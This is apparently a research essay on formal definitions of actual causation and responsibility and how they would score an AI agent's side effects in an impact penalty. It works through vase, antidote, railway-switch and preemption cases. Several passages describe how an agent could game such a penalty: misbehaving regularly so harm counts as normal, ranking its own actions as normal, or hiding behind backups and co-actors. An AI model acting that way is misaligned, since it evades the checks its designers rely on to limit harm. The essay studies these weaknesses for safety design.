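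This seems to be the right distinction between the two cases. The ball was a threat to the vase whatever the robot did, whereas the poison was a threat only because of the antidote. But we can draw this distinction only after specifying which states are defaults. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* makes this explicit by including a list of default and deviant values in the causal model, alongside the equations.

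### Requiring a normal witness

Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) instead ranks whole worlds by how normal they are. Halpern started from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's observation that people imagining how events might have gone differently tend to undo the exceptional parts and leave the routine parts alone. If someone leaves work at the usual 5:30 and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic, we blame the traffic, although leaving at 5:20 would also have helped. Halpern also argued that no fixed list of far-fetched contingencies can solve the problem, because whether a contingency is reasonable depends on what actually happened.

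Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, developed this into a general rule. A *world* here assigns a value to every variable in the model except the background ones, and it does not have to obey the equations. A *normality ordering*, written ⪰, compares worlds, so that s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. The rule adds one requirement to AC2(a). If s_w is the world that results from changing the cause and imposing the contingency, and s_u is the actual world, then

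s_w ⪰ s_u

As a guideline, one world is more normal than another if some variables take more typical values in it and none take less typical ones. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable, and the witness fails. Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that variables typically obey their equations, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

In the first antidote case, suppose coffee typically contains neither poison nor antidote. The actual world has the antidote and no poison, and the witness world has the poison and no antidote. The two worlds are incomparable in normality, so the antidote is not a cause. The absence of poison is not a cause either, because it requires the same witness world. Halpern and Hitchcock are content with both results.

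The result depends on allowing incomparable worlds. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) used numerical ranks instead, with higher ranks for less normal worlds. Coffee with neither substance had rank 0, coffee with one of them had rank 1, and coffee with both had rank 2. The witness world could not have a higher rank than the actual one. They concluded that the antidote was not a cause, but their ranks imply that it was, because both worlds have rank 1 and the witness is therefore allowed. Numerical ranks give the intended verdict only if an unneeded antidote is more normal than a poisoning, and in the later paper they say that this ordering does not seem so natural.

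The second antidote case is harder. If 0 is typical for both A and P, the witness world (A = 0, P = 1) looks more normal than the actual one (A = 1, P = 1), because A is more typical and P is the same. The antidote would then remain a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this way of thinking a subtle mistake. Because P depends on A, they say, we should rank the ways in which it might depend on A:

1. No poison goes in, whatever happens with the antidote.
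2. Poison goes in only if the antidote does.
3. Poison goes in regardless.

These correspond to a poisoner with harmless, deceitful and murderous intentions, in decreasing order of typicality. The poisoner is deceitful in the actual world and murderous in the witness world. The witness world is now less typical in this respect but more typical in another, so it fails the normality condition and the antidote is not a cause.

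Adding the poisoner's intentions to the model as a variable also gives this verdict, without ranking forms of dependence. Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that such a variable can always be constructed, but it may not correspond to anything real. A person who hears the story can guess the poisoner's intentions, but an agent that has learned only that poison follows antidote has no obvious grounds for ranking "regardless" below "only if".

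The ordering also allows *graded causation*, in which one cause is better than another if its most normal witness is more normal. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a match on board a ship ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurer suffers a large loss and a ruined insurance executive commits suicide. The suicide depends on the match only if rum is nearby, other fuel is near the rum, this insurer has covered the ship and the executive is unstable. For the suicide to depend on the insurer's loss, the executive only has to be unstable, so the loss is a better cause of the suicide than the match is. A similar grading would be useful in an impact measure because it would give less weight to remote and freakish consequences, but graded causation only ranks causes, and an impact penalty requires amounts.

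### The railway switch

In another of Hall's cases, an engineer flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Philosophers also use *switch* to mean any event, like this flip, that selects the route to an outcome that either route would have produced. Most people would not call the flip a cause of the arrival.

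Let F stand for the flip, LB and RB for the left and right tracks being blocked, and T for the train's arrival:

T = (F and not RB) or (not F and not LB)

Suppose someone flips a switch that sends a train down the right track instead of the left. Both tracks are clear, and the train arrives. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the flip is a cause of the arrival, because if the left track had been blocked, the train would have arrived only if the switch had been flipped. The normality rule excludes this scenario as a witness, because a blocked track is less typical than a clear one, so the flip no longer counts as a cause.

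In a variant from Schumacher, whom Halpern cites, both tracks are blocked, so the train doesn't arrive. Under the earlier definitions, the flip is a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because the train would have got through without the flip if the left track had been clear. The normality rule doesn't change this result, because clearing the left track makes the world more normal, so the witness passes.

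Halpern says that this becomes a non-problem under the 2015 definition, because the left track was in fact blocked and must stay blocked in the test. That is true of the flip alone, but the flip and the blockage on the left together satisfy the definition, since the train gets through if both are undone but not if only one of them is. So the flip is still part of a cause, and the witness is still normal enough. A measure that counts parts of causes would penalize an agent for sending a train down one blocked track instead of another.

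Hall's own model of the story has variables LT and RT for the train going left and going right, with LT = not F, RT = F and T = LT or RT. With LT frozen at 0, the train arrives only if the engineer flips the switch, so the flip is a cause under all three definitions. Halpern uses normality to block this verdict. He judges the witness, a world in which the switch is set to the left but the train doesn't go left, to be less normal than what happened. Halpern and Hitchcock had objected to the variables themselves, arguing that a train cannot be on both tracks at once.

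### Is the vase witness normal enough?

Hall's equations for the train are the same as the equations for the vase, with the left-hand track replacing the ball. Halpern's reason for excluding the witness in the train case therefore creates a problem in the vase case.

Under the 2015 definition, the only witness for the swing is the world where the arm stays still and the ball misses anyway. Judged one variable at a time, this world is more normal than the actual one, because the arm is at rest and the vase is whole, but it breaks the equation for CH. Halpern doesn't use the normality rule to reach his verdict on Suzy's rock, so he doesn't address whether the corresponding world, in which Billy's accurate throw misses, is normal enough. In the same paper, he excludes the second antidote witness because it contradicts the story, and by that standard the vase witness should fail too.

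If it does fail, the verdict on the ball also changes. Removing both the swing and the ball's flight saves the vase without violating any equation. Neither is now a cause alone, so the minimality condition AC3 no longer excludes the pair, and each becomes part of a cause. A measure that counted parts of causes would still penalize the robot, but the definition would no longer distinguish the arm that smashed the vase from the ball that never touched it.

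Halpern and Hitchcock face the same difficulty in a case where an assassin poisons a drink and a backup would have done so otherwise. Their witness is a world where neither the assassin nor the backup poisons the drink, which they count as more normal because poisoning is wrong and unusual. They concede that this is an exception to their assumption that variables typically obey their equations. They can avoid the exception by adding a variable for whether the backup was ready. The witness then becomes a world with no backup, where every variable obeys its equation.

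The same repair works for the vase under the 2005 definition because it lets us remove the ball. The 2015 definition doesn't allow this, so the repair fails there. Going back to the 2005 definition has a drawback, though, since Halpern and Hitchcock say their proposal doesn't address Weslake's counterexamples or the ones about voting.

The 2011 version of the rule offers another solution, because it requires only that *some* sufficiently normal world contains the changed cause and the frozen values. In the vase case, the arm must stay still and the ball must not hit, so a world with no ball qualifies. In the second antidote case, the world must have poison and no antidote, which breaks the equation P = A whatever the other values are. If the ranking treats a broken equation as abnormal enough, the 2011 rule combined with the 2015 definition gets both cases right. The later version of the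 rule loses this advantage because it compares the exact witness world instead.

The vase witness would count as normal if the agent considered all balls that children throw indoors, because most of them miss the vase, but not if it considered only balls already on course for a vase. The agent would have to choose which group to use, and that choice would determine whether the swing was a cause.

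### Where an agent would get its defaults

Choosing defaults is similar to choosing a baseline, which designers of impact penalties already have to do. Some candidate defaults are almost the same as the familiar baselines and fail in the same cases.

One could treat the initial state as the default, so that every later change is atypical. Halpern and Hitchcock mention this as a way to represent the view that causal judgments depend on a system's starting conditions. It corresponds to the starting-state baseline, which fails in the case of a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry person. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the belt. The witness that would make this a cause of the person's hunger is a world where the sushi arrives. If arrival counts as atypical because the sushi started elsewhere, the witness can fail, in which case the agent is not a cause of the hunger.

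Another option is to define the default as what the system does when nobody disturbs it, as a body in Newtonian physics keeps moving at a constant velocity. For the agent's own actions, the default would be a null action such as switching off its motors. This is close to the inaction baseline, and it requires deciding what counts as doing nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether holding one's breath is an event or just the absence of breathing. The same question arises for a robot holding up a shelf. If the default is motors off, then a world where the robot keeps holding the shelf is less normal than one where it lets go, so letting go would never count as a cause of the shelf's fall. Likewise, under the inaction baseline, the robot could drop the shelf without a penalty.

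An agent could instead estimate typical values from observed frequencies, without human input, but harm that happens often enough would then count as normal. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised the case of a neighbor who agrees to water someone's flowers but is known to be unreliable, and asked whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would consider such a neighbor less of a cause, but no less morally to blame. An agent that learned its defaults from data that included its own behavior could lower its future penalties by misbehaving regularly.

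Human norms handle some cases that the other options can't. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to a patient and forgets to treat him. Any of the others could have treated him, so by the but-for test all 100 omissions are causes of his continued illness. Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 1 to the world where the assigned doctor treats him, rank 2 to what happened and rank 3 to a world where another doctor treats him, with lower ranks more normal. Of the two alternatives, only the rank 1 world is normal enough to be a witness, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. A system with many AI agents would need something like this, because almost any of them could have prevented almost any failure.

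But norms also make one agent's causal status depend on how others behave. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about a receptionist who couldn't take an important message because a professor and an administrative assistant had each taken a pen, leaving none. Only administrative assistants were allowed to take pens. People rated their agreement that each had caused the problem on a scale from −3 to 3, averaging 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. A later experiment by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose used a scale from 1 to 7, and the ratings were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When the story allowed professors to take pens too, the assistant's rating rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed. An agent whose penalty followed these judgments would receive a smaller penalty whenever someone else involved had broken a rule.

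The norms must also be known before judging what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a norm such as "don't cause problems" doesn't help, because nobody can tell whether an action violated it without first deciding what the action caused. For the same reason, "avoid side effects" cannot supply the defaults for a measure of side effects.

Defaults require more choices than a baseline, which specifies only one course of events. A normality ordering depends on what is typical for every variable, and sometimes on what is typical of how variables depend on each other. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeler can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness for that claim. They reply that people can criticize an ordering on rational grounds. But an agent with some influence over its own ordering would have an incentive to rank whatever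 it does as normal.

### The case against defaults

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that causal models don't need defaults. They think the troublesome cases come from badly chosen models, and that norms affect causal judgments through a general feature of human thinking that isn't specific to causation.

The first antidote case supports them. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves describe an arguably better treatment of it, which uses the 2005 definition without a normality ordering. It adds a variable N for whether the antidote neutralizes poison, with N = P and A, and S = N or not P. Nothing was neutralized, so N = 0. In the contingency where there is poison, resetting N to 0 kills the victim even with the antidote, so AC2(b) fails and the antidote is not a cause. The new variable also works for the 2015 definition. With N frozen at 0, adding poison is enough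 to kill the victim, so the absence of poison is a cause by itself and the antidote is no longer part of a cause.

In the second antidote case, the same variable makes no difference. The antidote neutralized some poison, so N = 1, and if we hold P at 1 and remove the antidote, N falls to 0 and the victim dies. A defender of models without defaults could look for another variable or accept that the antidote was a cause, as a minority of people do.

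Part of the disagreement about the influence of norms is over what the word "cause" is for. John Stuart Mill held that we have no right to single out one of the conditions of an event as its cause, and David Lewis wanted nothing to do with such "invidious discrimination". Halpern and Hitchcock agree that the equations should be free of norms, but think norms belong in actual causation because people use this more specialized notion after the event to assign responsibility and decide what to correct.

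This is a reasonable defense of defaults as an account of human judgment, but it is less encouraging for an impact measure. A general penalty on change was meant to spare designers from listing what people care about, and a normality ordering based on human norms would require much of that list.

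## Later definitions that add a test of production

Several later definitions try to do without defaults and normality orderings. They use only the equations and the context, but they require more of a cause than dependence under some contingency. The case behind most of them is a switch that sends current through one of two circuits. Let S stand for the switch's position, C1 and C2 for current in the first and second circuits, and Y for a light that comes on if either circuit has current:

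- C1 = S
- C2 = not S
- Y = C1 or C2

S = 1, so C1 = 1, C2 = 0 and the light is on. If S were 0, the second circuit would light it instead. These are Hall's equations for the train, with circuits in place of tracks, so all three Halpern–Pearl definitions count the switch's position as a cause of the light. The 2015 definition does so because, if we freeze C2 at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0, neither circuit has current and the light goes off. *Causality Without Causal Models* explains that freezing the variables off a path isolates the influence along it. The switch affects the light along the path through the first circuit, but its position makes no difference to whether the light comes on, and most people would not call it a cause.

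Suppose heavy rain is about to flood a cellar, and a robot turns a valve so that the water comes in through the left pipe instead of the right one. A measure based on the 2015 definition would penalize the robot for the flood. It would also do so if the robot left the valve alone, because the same reasoning would then apply to the right pipe. The penalty therefore can't influence what the robot does with the valve, though it could discourage the robot from taking a job that involves one.

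The but-for test would not count the robot at the valve as a cause, but it would not count the robot that smashed the vase as one either. Andreas and Günther (2022) argue in *Actual causation* that accounts based on contingencies give the wrong result on switches because of the same strategy that lets them handle preemption.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, trace the difficulty to two ideas of causation, either of which can hold without the other. *Dependence* means that the outcome would change if the cause did. *Production* means that the cause passes its influence to the outcome through a chain of intermediate events. The swing produced the breakage, although the breakage did not depend on it.

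One way to make production precise comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, who proposed in the 1980s that a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) of actual conditions. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) translates this into structural equations. A set of values is *sufficient* for Y = y if the equation for Y gives y whatever values the other variables take. X = x is a *direct NESS-cause* of Y = y if some set of actual values that includes X = x is sufficient for Y = y, but is no longer sufficient when X = x is removed. X = x is a *NESS-cause* of Y = y if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from X = x to Y = y.

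In the vase case, R = 1 is sufficient for RH = 1, which is sufficient for V = 1, so the swing is a NESS-cause of the breakage. The ball is not a NESS-cause, since it could affect the vase only through CH, and CH is 0 because the arm hit, which has nothing to do with the ball being in flight. Neither result requires considering a contingency. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) implements a version of Wright's test as a logic program and prefers the test partly because interventions bring non-factual elements into the inquiry.

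But the NESS test also counts the switch as a cause of the light, since S = 1 is sufficient for C1 = 1 and C1 = 1 is sufficient for Y = 1. It can even count a robot's standing still as a cause of a broken vase. If the arm doesn't move and the ball breaks the vase, R = 0 is sufficient for RH = 0, and RH = 0 together with the ball's flight is sufficient for CH = 1, which breaks the vase. Beckers calls the same verdict unacceptable in the matching case where Suzy doesn't throw.

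*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* compares twelve ways of formalizing Wright's NESS idea and proves that one of them is equivalent to the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition. In that formalization, a set of variables is sufficient if fixing their values yields the outcome in the actual context while all other variables follow their equations. The 2001 and 2005 Halpern–Pearl definitions are not equivalent to any of the twelve.

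### Would the alternative have produced the same outcome?

The switch seems not to be a cause because either position would have lit the light in much the same way. Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, state a general principle along these lines, which they call asymmetry. If an event causes an outcome, then the event's absence would not also have caused it. Their definition counts X = x as a cause of Y = y if two conditions hold:

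- X = x is a NESS-cause of Y = y.
- For some alternative value x′, if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have been a NESS-cause of Y = y.

The switch fails the second condition, because S = 0 would have lit the light through the second circuit. The robot's standing still also does not count as a cause, because swinging would have broken the vase too. Unfortunately, the robot's swinging does not count as a cause either, because standing still would have been a NESS-cause of the breakage, by the chain through RH and CH above.

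Beckers and Vennekens (2018), in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, avoid this result by adding times to the model. Their approach would replace RH and CH with variables for whether the arm and the ball reach the vase's position, so that the vase breaks if either arrives. Both do, but the ball arrives after the vase has broken, and a cause can't come later than its effect. The arm's stillness would no longer help the ball arrive, so the swing passes the asymmetry test. Beckers and Vennekens object that freezing CH at 0, as Halpern and Pearl do, ignores the reason the ball didn't hit, which is that it came too late. An agent that predicts its environment step by step would have these times available.

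Event times don't help in cases of *early preemption*, where the backup never starts. In an example from Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots the victim, and a supervisor would have shot if the trainee had lost his nerve. By the asymmetry test, the trainee's shot is not a cause of the death, because if he had held fire, the supervisor would have shot. Beckers and Vennekens defended this verdict on probabilistic grounds, but Beckers later looked for a definition that reverses it.

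His *counterfactual NESS* definition requires that X = x be a NESS-cause of Y = y along some path, and that some other value of X would not be a NESS-cause of Y = y along that path or any path made only of its variables. The robot's swing breaks the vase through RH. Standing still would break it through RH and CH, and CH is not on the swing's path, so the swing is a cause. The trainee's shot is a cause for the same reason. When the robot stands still, its stillness is not a cause, because a swing would have broken the vase through RH alone, and RH is on the path from stillness.

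However, comparing the routes makes the switch count as a cause again, because S = 1 works through C1 and S = 0 would work through C2. Lee and Bareinboim point out that Beckers's paper doesn't discuss this consequence.

### Cutting arrows out of the model

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, instead asks what statements about actual causes are useful for. He answers that they help people learn and communicate causal models. Someone unsure of a model should also take seriously simpler models with fewer arrows between variables, and a causal statement means that the outcome depends on the cause in at least one of them.

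To express this, he allows *nondeterministic* equations, which can permit several values instead of one. Removing the arrow from one variable to another lets the second take any value that the first could have given it. The removal must break the last route between the two variables and be consistent with what actually happened. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if Y might have been different had X been different in some model simplified this way.

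For the vase, we remove the arrow from CH to V. The vase then breaks if the arm hits, and may or may not break if it doesn't. Had the arm stayed still, the vase might have survived, so the swing is a cause. The ball is not a cause, because every permitted simplification removes its connection to the vase, and in the full model the breakage doesn't depend on it.

This definition also corrects a fault in the one Beckers proposed in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*. Suppose the robot stands still and the ball breaks the vase. Under the older definition, the robot's standing still counts as a cause of the break if the model contains a variable for whether the arm would have been accurate, but not if the model omits that variable. Under the new definition, it is not a cause in either model.

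In the switch example, however, the new definition does no better than counterfactual NESS. Lee and Bareinboim prove this by removing the arrow from C2 to Y. With S = 0, the first circuit then has no current, so the light might have stayed off, and the switch counts as a cause.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim combine dependence, production and asymmetry in one definition, *productive actual causation*. Suppose X = x and Y = y both happened. X = x causes Y = y if there is an alternative value x′, and a set of other variables W (possibly empty) with values w′, that meet four requirements:

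- **Eligible witness:** changing X to x′ with nothing else fixed would leave every variable in W at its actual value. The values w′ themselves need not be actual ones.
- **Dependence:** setting X to x′ and W to w′ changes Y. No smaller selection of these variables could change Y, where X may only be set to x′ but the others may take any value.
- **Production:** some path of arrows leads from X to Y without passing through W. Every intermediate variable on it changes value under the intervention and is itself a cause of Y = y by this same definition.
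- **Asymmetry:** if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the dependence and production requirements for Y = y.

The new restriction on witnesses rules out the switch as a cause before the tests of production or asymmetry apply. Changing S changes both circuits, so neither is an eligible witness. With nothing held fixed, setting S to 0 leaves the light on, so the light does not depend on S.

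The swing passes all four requirements:

1. Moving the arm or not makes no difference to whether the child throws the ball, so C is eligible. We set C to 0.
2. With R = 0 and C = 0, the vase survives. Changing only one of them would not save it, so dependence holds.
3. The path runs from R through RH to V. RH changes from 1 to 0, and the same contingency with no ball shows that RH = 1 is a cause of the breakage. Production holds.
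4. If the arm had stayed still, the ball would have broken the vase. But the breakage would not have depended on the stillness, because a swing breaks the vase whether or not there is a ball. Asymmetry holds.

To test the ball, we can set RH to 0 as a contingency. The vase then breaks only if there is a ball, so dependence holds. But the only path from the ball to the vase runs through CH, which was 0 in reality and is still 0 when we remove the ball. Nothing changes along the path, so production fails.

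The contingency for the swing is a world with no ball and a still arm. It doesn't need a ball that flies at an unprotected vase and misses, the feature that made the 2015 witness hard to defend as normal. However, the check on RH still requires a world in which the arm swings without hitting anything.

Lee and Bareinboim compare the definitions on the switch, the rock-throwing version of the vase case, and a fire with two sufficient sources. Their comparison gives these verdicts:

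| Definition | Is the switch a cause? | Is the swing a cause? | Is each source of the fire a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people's judgment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern–Pearl, all three versions | Yes | Yes | Yes (2015: only as part of a joint cause) |
| NESS with asymmetry, without times | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nondeterministic extension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
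| Productive actual causation | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last definition matches most people's judgments in all three columns. The comparison leaves out theories that need information beyond the equations, such as a normality ordering. It also tests Beckers and Vennekens's definition without the arrival times they added for cases like the vase, which makes that definition look weaker than it is.

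### Cases outside the table

Besides these three cases, the new definition handles several others that caused trouble earlier. In the second antidote case, the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Removing the antidote removes the poison, so the poison is not an eligible witness. The victim therefore survives without the antidote, and the antidote is not a cause of the survival. For the same reason, a robot that lays a sheet over the carpet before painting would not be penalized for the clean carpet.

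The definition also doesn't count an engineer's flip of a switch as a cause of a train's arrival when both tracks are clear, even in the model with separate variables for blocked tracks. The flip doesn't affect whether the left track is blocked, so we may suppose that it is blocked, and the arrival then depends on the flip. But if the engineer had not flipped the switch, the arrival would have depended in the same way on not flipping it, given a blocked right track, so the asymmetry condition fails. The same reasoning applies when both tracks are blocked and the train never arrives, a case that the normality rule did not fix.

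Halpern proved that adding variables to a model can make a verdict alternate forever between "cause" and "not a cause". Lee and Bareinboim also show that under their definition, the verdict in his series of ever larger models settles on "not a cause". Whether verdicts are stable under added variables in general remains open.

The definition does less well on the first antidote case. It counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because it treats the case like the fire with two sufficient sources. Lee and Bareinboim accept this, and regard normality as a separate layer that can be added to any structural definition.

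A more serious problem is that the rule against superfluous changes, like the 2015 definition, doesn't count the shot of a henchman who shoots alongside the gang leader as a cause. The death depends on the henchman's shot only if the leader doesn't shoot, and the leader not shooting would have been enough to save the victim. An AI agent that joins its operator in causing damage would therefore still avoid a penalty. The untimed asymmetry definition and counterfactual NESS both count the henchman's shot, which was sufficient for the death, as a cause.

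Verdicts can also still depend on options that nobody took. In Dyrkolbotn's poison case, whether Jane is a cause depends on what else Julie could have done, as it does under the 2015 definition.

### Backups that wait

Early preemption is the most troublesome limit for an impact measure. Suppose one AI agent carries out a harmful task while a second stands ready to take over, much as in Arbital's example. What the second agent does depends on what the first does, so the second's inaction is not an eligible witness. The harm happens whether or not the first agent acts, and productive actual causation does not count its action as a cause, just as an inaction baseline would not count the harm as its impact. Even the vase case becomes a switch if the model treats the ball's flight as a background fact instead of a variable.

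Lee and Bareinboim offer two repairs. One is to describe the outcome in more detail. If V records who broke the vase, then the first agent is a but-for cause of "broken by the first agent". They illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who each send a file to a server that keeps whichever arrives first. Alice's file arrives first, so only she caused her own file to be on the server, but if the model records just that *some* file is there, both are causes. However, this repair also makes a switch a cause of the outcome if Y records which circuit lit the light. The choice of outcome values therefore determines whom the measure penalizes.

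The other repair borrows a legal doctrine under which a voluntary act by someone else breaks a causal chain. The modeler marks certain variables as the choices of *actors*, cuts the arrows into them and keeps them at their actual values. With the second agent's inaction fixed, the harm depends on the first agent, so the first agent counts as a cause. The modeler needs extra information about which variables represent agents' choices, but the designer of a system of AI agents usually has it.

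The definition also covers only single-variable causes. Lee and Bareinboim provide an algorithm for these and leave joint causes for future work. An agent's behavior over an episode is a long series of actions, so an impact measure would have to test the actions one at a time or combine them into one variable with very many values.

### Removing facts instead of changing them

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther take a different approach in *A Lewisian regularity theory* (2024). A regularity theory asks whether the laws and some of the actual facts imply the outcome once we add the cause, without asking what would have happened otherwise. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, sets out their most recent version, which works roughly as follows:

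1. Keep the equations for everything downstream of the cause. Delete facts about what happened until the rest no longer settles whether the cause or the outcome occurred, but delete no more than necessary.
2. Put the cause back. It counts as a cause if the outcome now follows.
3. Any deleted fact that is neither upstream nor downstream of the cause must be deviant, in the sense of departing from its default.

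In the vase case, we can keep the fact that the ball didn't hit, but we have to delete the fact that it was in flight, because together the two would imply that the arm got there first. The remaining facts don't determine whether the arm swung or whether the vase broke. If we add the fact that the arm swung, they imply that the vase broke, so the swing is a cause. In the switch case, the equations alone imply that the light is on, whatever the switch's position. The switch is therefore not a cause, because no deletion can leave open whether the light is on.

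The theory thus separates the two cases, but the third condition makes its verdicts depend on defaults. Beckers tests it with a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate instead. The equations match those for the trainee assassin. The theory lets us delete the supervising assassin's readiness because it violates a moral norm, so the trainee's shot is a cause of the death. We may not delete the supervising surgeon's readiness, which the norms require, so the operation is not a cause of the patient's survival. A penalty based on this theory would treat a robot that destroys a document differently depending on whether a vandal or a clerk following a schedule would otherwise have destroyed it.

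*Causation, Production, and Dependence* also aims to count preempting causes as causes and exclude switches, and it adds the requirement that verdicts stay the same across suitable models. It treats production as a chain of variables that each take a deviant value, so its definition also depends on which values are defaults.

### Disagreement about switches

All of this assumes that a switch is not a cause. Beckers reports that this is the majority view, but he doubts that such intuitions can decide between definitions. One of the seven definitions Andreas and Günther have proposed counts the switch as a cause. In their earlier papers they held that the structure of the equations distinguishes switches from early preemption and criticized rival theories for missing the difference. In later papers they needed deviance to get the intended verdict on some models of the switch. Researchers also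 disagree about which equations represent the railway story, and Hitchcock used one alternative model to challenge the supposed contrast with early preemption.

Beckers's own later definitions count the switch as a cause. This is less strange given that he wants causal statements to convey how a model's variables are connected. "The switch caused the light" conveys a true connection, since the current reached the light through the switch.

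An impact measure can avoid part of this dispute. The robot at the valve is a but-for cause of water in the left-hand pipe, and of anything that gets wet only because the water came that way. A measure based on any definition here that counts but-for causes as causes would penalize the robot for wetting a carpet that the other route would have left dry. The dispute is only about the flood itself, which would have happened by either route.

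## Turning a yes-or-no causal verdict into a penalty

Even if everyone agreed on the right definition, an agent couldn't use it directly as a penalty. Each definition takes one named outcome and one context that has already occurred, and returns a yes or a no. A robot deciding whether to swing its arm needs a number before it knows whether a ball will be in flight, and it has no list of outcomes to check. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues observe in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* that most definitions of responsibility for multi-agent systems also apply only after the event.

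A penalty for an action a could take the form

Σ w(φ) · b(a, φ)

The sum runs over a list of outcomes φ. The weight w(φ) is how much φ matters, and b(a, φ) is how strongly the agent expects a to cause φ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a similar trade-off, in which agents choose strategies by balancing a measure of responsibility against expected reward. The literature on actual causation has a well-developed candidate for b, but the list of outcomes and their weights are harder to find.

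### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade a cause by how much of the actual situation would have to change before the outcome depended on it. If X = x is a cause of φ, its *degree of responsibility* is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables, apart from X, that a witness moves away from their actual values. If X = x is not a cause, the degree is 0. A but-for cause has k = 0 and so has degree 1.

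Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is a but-for cause and has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is a but-for cause, so each vote has degree 1/6. At 1001–0 the degree is 1/501.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If no component has a high degree of responsibility for a system's working, the system can survive several failures. This property is less desirable when the outcome is damage, because redundancy lowers the degree of responsibility of everyone who took part.

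In a later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and lists alternatives. The degree could fall exponentially, as 1/2^k, or some variables could count for more than others. He gives the example of two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and both support the winner. If the first voter can split the block, the second has degree 1/2, since a 4–4 split would make the second voter's 3 votes decisive. The degree would still be 1/2 if the second voter had one vote and the first had a thousand. Halpern suggests counting how many of the first voter's alternatives make the second voter decisive. Three of the eight do, which gives 3/8. He says he has not explored what else this change would imply.

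### Three ways of counting

The witness for the robot's swing sets R to 0 and freezes CH at its actual value of 0. No variable except R has moved, so k = 0 and the swing has degree 1, just as if there had been no ball. Chockler and Halpern also get degree 1 for Suzy's throw, but only if we allow a witness world where Billy's accurate rock misses an unprotected bottle. Otherwise, we have to remove Billy's throw, which moves one variable and lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. They give 1/2 in their introduction without mentioning that it depends on excluding that world.

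This count was designed for the 2001 definition, whose witnesses can change the values of variables. Witnesses under the 2015 definition only freeze variables at their actual values, so k would be 0 for every single-event cause. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) therefore uses a rule from Halpern's book. The degree is 1/(c + f), where c is the number of variables in the cause and f is the number frozen, for the cause and witness that make c + f smallest. If a plan needs n tasks and nobody does any of them, all n omissions together form the cause and each has degree 1/n.

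For the vase, the cause is the swing and the one frozen variable is CH, so the degree is 1/2. Suppose nine children have thrown balls, any of which would have broken the vase. If the arm stays still, the vase survives only if all nine balls miss, so we have to freeze nine variables and the degree falls to 1/10. But if we add one variable for "some ball hits" and let the vase depend on that instead of on each ball separately, we only have to freeze the new variable, and the degree returns to 1/2 even though the scene is the same.

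*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) uses a third rule, which divides 1 by the size of the smallest cause that contains the event and ignores whatever is frozen. It also proposes a version that accounts for how far each variable has to move, which would suit quantities such as kilograms of pollutant.

The table applies the first rule to the 2001 definition and the other two to the 2015 definition. The last row uses another of Halpern's examples, in which either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, and added variables record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. If we freeze "match alone" at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself.

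| Event and case | Variables moved | Cause plus frozen variables | Size of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing, one ball | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Swing, nine balls | 1 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Swing, nine balls and "some ball hits" | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One vote in an 11–0 election | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Lightning, two sufficient sources | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lightning, with variables for how the fire started | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

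Under each rule, adding a variable to the model can change the penalty for the same events. The second rule's penalty depends on how the model describes the balls, and the other two depend on how it describes the fire.

Two systems for investigating failures among AI agents, both from August 2026, differ on whether the degree applies to the 2015 definition. According to *HANSARD*, it does not, because k counts variables set to non-actual values and the 2015 definition has none. *HANSARD* instead reports separately the number of agents whose inaction had to be frozen. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) use the same formula as Alechina and colleagues and say it recovers the original degree. It does for the fire with two sufficient sources, but in the vase case the original degree is 1 and their formula would give 1/2. The original formula therefore doesn't carry over unchanged, but Halpern had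 already endorsed a replacement.

### Lowering one's own degree

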